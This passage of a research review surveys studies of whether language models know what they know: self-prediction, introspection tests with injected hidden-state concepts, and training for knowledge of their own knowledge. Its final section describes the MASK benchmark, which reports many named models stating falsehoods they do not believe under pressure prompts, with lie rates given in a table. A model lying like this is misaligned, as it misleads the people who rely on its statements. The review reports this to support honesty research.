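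Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for that hidden information. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states of either that model or a different model that read the same question. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own states gave no clear overall advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

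When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other wrong, probes of a model's own states predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than probes of the other model's states, in all nine comparisons. They did no better on maths. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. The 5% may overstate how much extra information a model's own states hold, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first will fail, which puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Still, the result is hard to explain unless some models' states carry information specific to them, so self-specific knowledge about facts probably exists. It is slight, though, and little of it seems to show in the answers that Moran and Whiting collected.

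### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known positive evidence concerns a different kind of self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would behave in imagined situations. For example, they might ask a model for the second letter of its response if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

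The researchers fine-tuned one model on such facts about itself and a second model on the same facts about the first. If only the facts mattered, both should predict the first model equally well, or the more capable one should do better. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

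Two further results are harder to explain by memorised facts. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, yet the trained models' predictions also matched how often they gave their second and third most likely responses. For example, a model asked for an animal might answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. After Llama was trained to predict its own behaviour, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama's behaviour. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's answers. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, although the new training included no prediction tasks.

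Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then identifying the property in question. This is consistent with the models' failure to predict the sentiment of a film review or the main character of a story they would write, since neither can be worked out in a single internal step. Self-prediction also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer under questioning. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

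*Would this change your answer?* (2026) later trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own responses. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, since the other model, trained on the same data, did just as well. Both are much smaller than the models that showed this advantage in 2024, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the advantage seems to depend on the task.

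Even a strong result here would be limited evidence about knowledge. Binder and colleagues point out that a property such as an answer's second letter is a simple function of the answer, but whether the answer is correct depends on the world, which the model cannot access directly. A model that can simulate its answer to "Who painted this?" can predict that it will say "Monet", and how consistently, without any indication of whether "Monet" is right. This ability is close to the consistency signal that Yax and colleagues found.

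### Training for self-knowledge

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train the ability to recognise known facts while excluding the easy ways to fake it. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They scored the two responses together:

| Answer to the question | Answer to "do you know?" | Reward |
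|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 2 |
| right | no | 1 |
| wrong | no | 1 |
| wrong | yes | 0 |

If the reward depended only on whether a model's claims about what it knows matched its answers, the model could score well by answering every question wrongly and always denying that it knew. The reward used here gives deliberate mistakes no advantage. Because the two responses come from separate conversations, the researchers used random search instead of ordinary gradient training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original weights towards those of the copies that did best.

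Simple agreement is a misleading measure for strong models. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the trivia questions right, and its claims of knowledge agreed with its answers 90.7% of the time. A model with the same accuracy that always answered "yes" would have agreed 92.7% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of "yes" among questions the model got right, the false alarm rate is the share of "yes" among those it got wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that always answers "yes" gets no credit. Rates of 69% and 31% give a d′ of about 1.

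Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95. Qwen2.5 3B, a far smaller model, rose from 0.29 to 1.02 with the training, and its trivia accuracy also rose. The AUROC of its confidence went from 0.60 to about 0.75. The skill partly carried over to a format not used in training. When the researchers allowed the model to reply "I don't know", the share of questions it answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 59.9% to 78.1%.

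Park and colleagues also tried to rule out mere familiarity with names. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained it for self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although nobody had ever asked it whether it knew them. This rules out familiarity with names from pretraining, but perhaps not familiarity with the questions. The model got about half of the invented questions right after learning half of them, so it could have earned much of the score by recognising which questions it had seen. The training clearly improved discrimination, but it remains unclear whether it gave the model knowledge that an outside model couldn't match, because none of these controls compares the model with an outside predictor.

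### The circuit for known names

A mechanism inside a model could in principle give better evidence than its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced what happens inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model when someone asks about a person. By default, one group of features pushes the model towards declining. When the question contains a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan's, other features suppress this default and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names on a question about an unknown person, the model invented an answer.

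This is a real mechanism for abstention, and it depends on what that model learned. It can fail when a person's name is familiar but the fact in question is not. The circuit then removes the tendency to decline when the model should decline.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, don't discuss the known-name circuit itself, but they give a reason why a circuit of this kind need not be introspection. Everything a language model does is a computation on its hidden states. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as positive, for example, but nobody regards that as introspection about its representation of the review. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection also needs a second-order representation, a state that represents something about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this with computer programs, all of which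 use the values in their memory, but only some of which can obtain a description of those values and act on it.

On this view, the known-name circuit could be a detector of familiar names that happens to control a refusal. It responds to the input based on its training, as a spam filter does, and an outsider could often predict its output from how well known the person is. It would count as introspection only if researchers showed that some part of the model represents the model's own lack of knowledge as such. The difference matters little to an operator who wants fewer invented biographies, but more to anyone who hopes the same ability will let a model report on its goals or reasoning.

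### Tests of introspection

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure a language model's ability to monitor itself, and that some studies reach opposite conclusions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposed four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must come from a representation of the state and not simply translate the state into words. This last criterion is close to the second-order condition of Singh and colleagues, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet it.

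Lindsey took a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's hidden states. The prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right strength and layer. They reported the concept before it had influenced any text from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

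Singh and colleagues argue that this experiment doesn't distinguish awareness of a changed internal state from a general sense that something is odd. They repeated it with open models and added trials in which only the prompt was strange, for example because it included a claim that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected injections fairly well but often labelled the strange prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate choice, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They couldn't run these tests on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter those models' hidden states.

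Researchers have re-examined experiments in which a model learns, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from its hidden states. A simple classifier that used only the input words did as well as the model. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a similar case, in which a model seemed to report its own sampling temperature correctly but was relying on the style of the text it had written.

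Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard the detection task is. They showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its hidden states on one of them, and asked which one it was. The fully trained base model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for random guessing, but a linear classifier could identify the disturbed sentence from the model's hidden states with 99.1% accuracy. After only 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier already reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads through any network of this design, so reporting it may not require a general ability to inspect internal states.

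*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance, and others that influence which position it reports. This ties the reports to specific mechanisms inside the model, which is the kind of evidence that Singh and colleagues asked for, though a simple detector could have such mechanisms too. Either way, researchers introduced the disturbances in these experiments. Detecting one is a different task from detecting that a fact is missing, and a firmly held false belief causes no disturbance to detect.

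### Sincerity

Tests of calibration usually ask neutral questions, and a model may give different answers when it has a reason to mislead. Evans and colleagues judged a machine's statements by whether they were true, which avoided the question of what the machine believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of belief, under which a model believes whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. The model lies if it states something else with the intent that someone accept it as true. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, which cites both Evans and colleagues and the 2021 safety agenda he led.

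MASK has 1,500 examples. Each pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance while it drafts a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including pressure to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to defend a falsehood the model has already stated. The researchers then ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two questions about related details if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has no belief and can't count as lying. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and the full procedure agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

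| Developer | Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 48.6% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 63.0% |

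Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are out of date. The separation between knowledge and honesty is more likely to last. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of a model's beliefs and −0.60 with its honesty score. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model can count as lying only if its answers are consistent, and larger models give consistent neutral answers more often.

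Ren and colleagues designed the scenarios to include an intent to mislead but did not check for that intent in each response. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be following instructions, and some readers would blame the person who gave them. To check whether the label of lying fits, the researchers followed up GPT-4o's responses by removing the pressure and asking whether it had lied. Its reply matched their verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

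Adding an instruction to be honest helped only somewhat, raising the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.8 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Training the models to keep their hidden states closer to those of an honest response raised the score by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

MASK tests plain statements, but the same method would work for confidence. If a model assigns 40% confidence to a product claim when asked neutrally but 90% when writing a sales pitch, a calibration test that uses only neutral questions will miss the misleading 90% that the customer reads.
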